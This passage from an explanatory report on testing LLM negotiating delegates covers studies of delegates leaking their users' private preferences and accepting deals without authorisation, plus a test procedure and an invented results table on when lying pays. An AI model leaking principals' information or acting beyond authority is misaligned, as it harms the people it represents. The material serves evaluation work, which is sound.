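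Liu tried several remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of duties made no significant difference. Software that blocked unauthorised acceptances stopped nearly all of them, but it couldn't stop leaks because it didn't read the delegate's messages. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) reported a similar result for 17 open-weight models that acted for users through a platform with its own aims. A checklist and a firewall each closed at most a small part of the gap between the models and a simple rule-based agent.

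Liu tested models with their reasoning switched off or set low, and didn't include the strongest commercial ones. The rule-based program also had an advantage, because its author knew how the benchmark labels sensitive documents. So although the results show that a high rate of closed deals is not enough to approve a delegate, they don't show how often a leading model would fail.

### A test procedure

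A designer can combine these methods into one test of the delegates and the protocol together.

1. Fix the exact version of each model, its instructions, the rule and the way the rule breaks ties. Collect each test principal's true preferences separately from its conversation with the delegate, so that misunderstandings show up as errors.
2. List the feasible misreports, such as the five false orderings of three machines or the 119 of five issues. For a price limit, try a range of false values. Add an instruction that lets the delegate know the truth but tells it to report whatever earns the most.
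3. Simulate many negotiations with honest instructions and with each misreport, and score every result by the principal's true preferences. Estimated regret is the average score from the best misreport minus the average score from honesty, or zero if no misreport does better.
4. Repeat the test with a strong delegate against a weak one, then swap their roles. Let each side make the first offer equally often. Include a program that searches for the best lie, because it may beat any available language model.
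5. Run series of ten or more rounds, once with the delegates' memory intact and once with a fresh start each round. In some series, have an honest principal's preferences really change, to see whether the other delegate treats the change as a lie.
6. Train an attacker to guess private preferences from the transcripts, and test it on transcripts it hasn't seen. Then give its guesses to a bargaining program to find out what the leak costs.
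7. Rerun the tests after every update to a model, its instructions or the rule.

In the third step, chance can make a useless lie look profitable. If one negotiation's result typically varies by about 1 point, 400 honest and 400 dishonest runs give the estimated gain a standard error of about 0.07 points, so a gain of 0.2 would stand out. But the more misreports the tester tries, the more likely at least one useless lie will appear to gain that much by luck. The tester should choose the best misreport from one set of runs and measure its gain in a fresh set. The test can also underestimate the gain from lying if the list leaves out the most profitable lie, and extra runs won't correct that. Dube warns that automated searches often underestimate regret for this reason.

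Testers should compare an attacker's success rate with how often someone could guess correctly from the result alone. If Ada and Ben take turns, the result reveals Ben's first choice and leaves two possible orderings of the rest, so a guess is right half the time. An attacker that is right 80% of the time must be learning from something else, such as the delegates' messages. After adding a defence, the tester should retrain the attacker on the new transcripts.

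Small updates may not need a full test. Dube proves that an update can raise the gain from lying by at most 2LnΔ, where n is the number of delegates, Δ is the furthest the update moves any delegate's message, and L is the most that a payoff changes when one message moves by one unit. Suppose an update moves two delegates' offers by at most $5, and each dollar changes a payoff by at most 1 cent. The gain can then rise by at most 2 × 0.01 × 2 × $5 = 20 cents. The bound works for prices if payoffs change smoothly, but it is little help with orderings, where swapping two items can change the whole split. Using it also requires the designer to know that an update has happened, and providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so the tests should run on a fixed schedule as well.

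### Reading the results

The numbers in this table are invented. They show what a test might find if Ada's and Ben's delegates exchange orderings and then negotiate a split. Ada's true ordering is always A, B, C. Ben is always honest, and the results are averages over his six possible orderings. The margin of error for Ada's gain is 0.1 points.

| Invented results | Ada honest: Ada, Ben | Ada's best lie: Ada, Ben | Ada's gain from lying |
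|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong delegates | 3.6, 3.6 | 3.6, 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Ada's delegate is stronger | 3.7, 3.4 | 4.1, 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Ben's delegate is stronger | 3.4, 3.7 | 3.3, 3.6 | −0.1 |
| Equally strong, with memory | 3.6, 3.5 | 3.9, 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Equally strong, after an update | 3.6, 3.6 | 3.8, 3.3 | 0.2 |

When Ada's delegate is stronger than Ben's, lying gains her 0.4 points and leaves Ben with 3, the same as he would get if neither side disclosed anything and they split every machine equally. A designer who tested only equally strong delegates would miss this and approve the protocol.

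When Ben's delegate is stronger, none of the lies raises Ada's score, so her estimated regret is zero. She still gets only 3.4 points when everyone is honest, because her delegate bargains less well than his. Preventing lies wouldn't help her, but a better delegate or a program that sets the split would.

With memory, Ada's delegate can use what it learned about Ben in earlier rounds, and lying becomes advantageous again. The designer could limit what delegates carry over from one round to the next, or use turn-taking, which gives each side 3.5 points on average and no reason to lie. The tested protocol is better than turn-taking for both sides only when the delegates are honest, equally strong and without memory, and then by just 0.1 points.

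The last row shows an update that created a reason to lie where there was none before. The designer should keep using the old version until the new one has been tested with unequal delegates and with memory, because the earlier results for those cases no longer apply.
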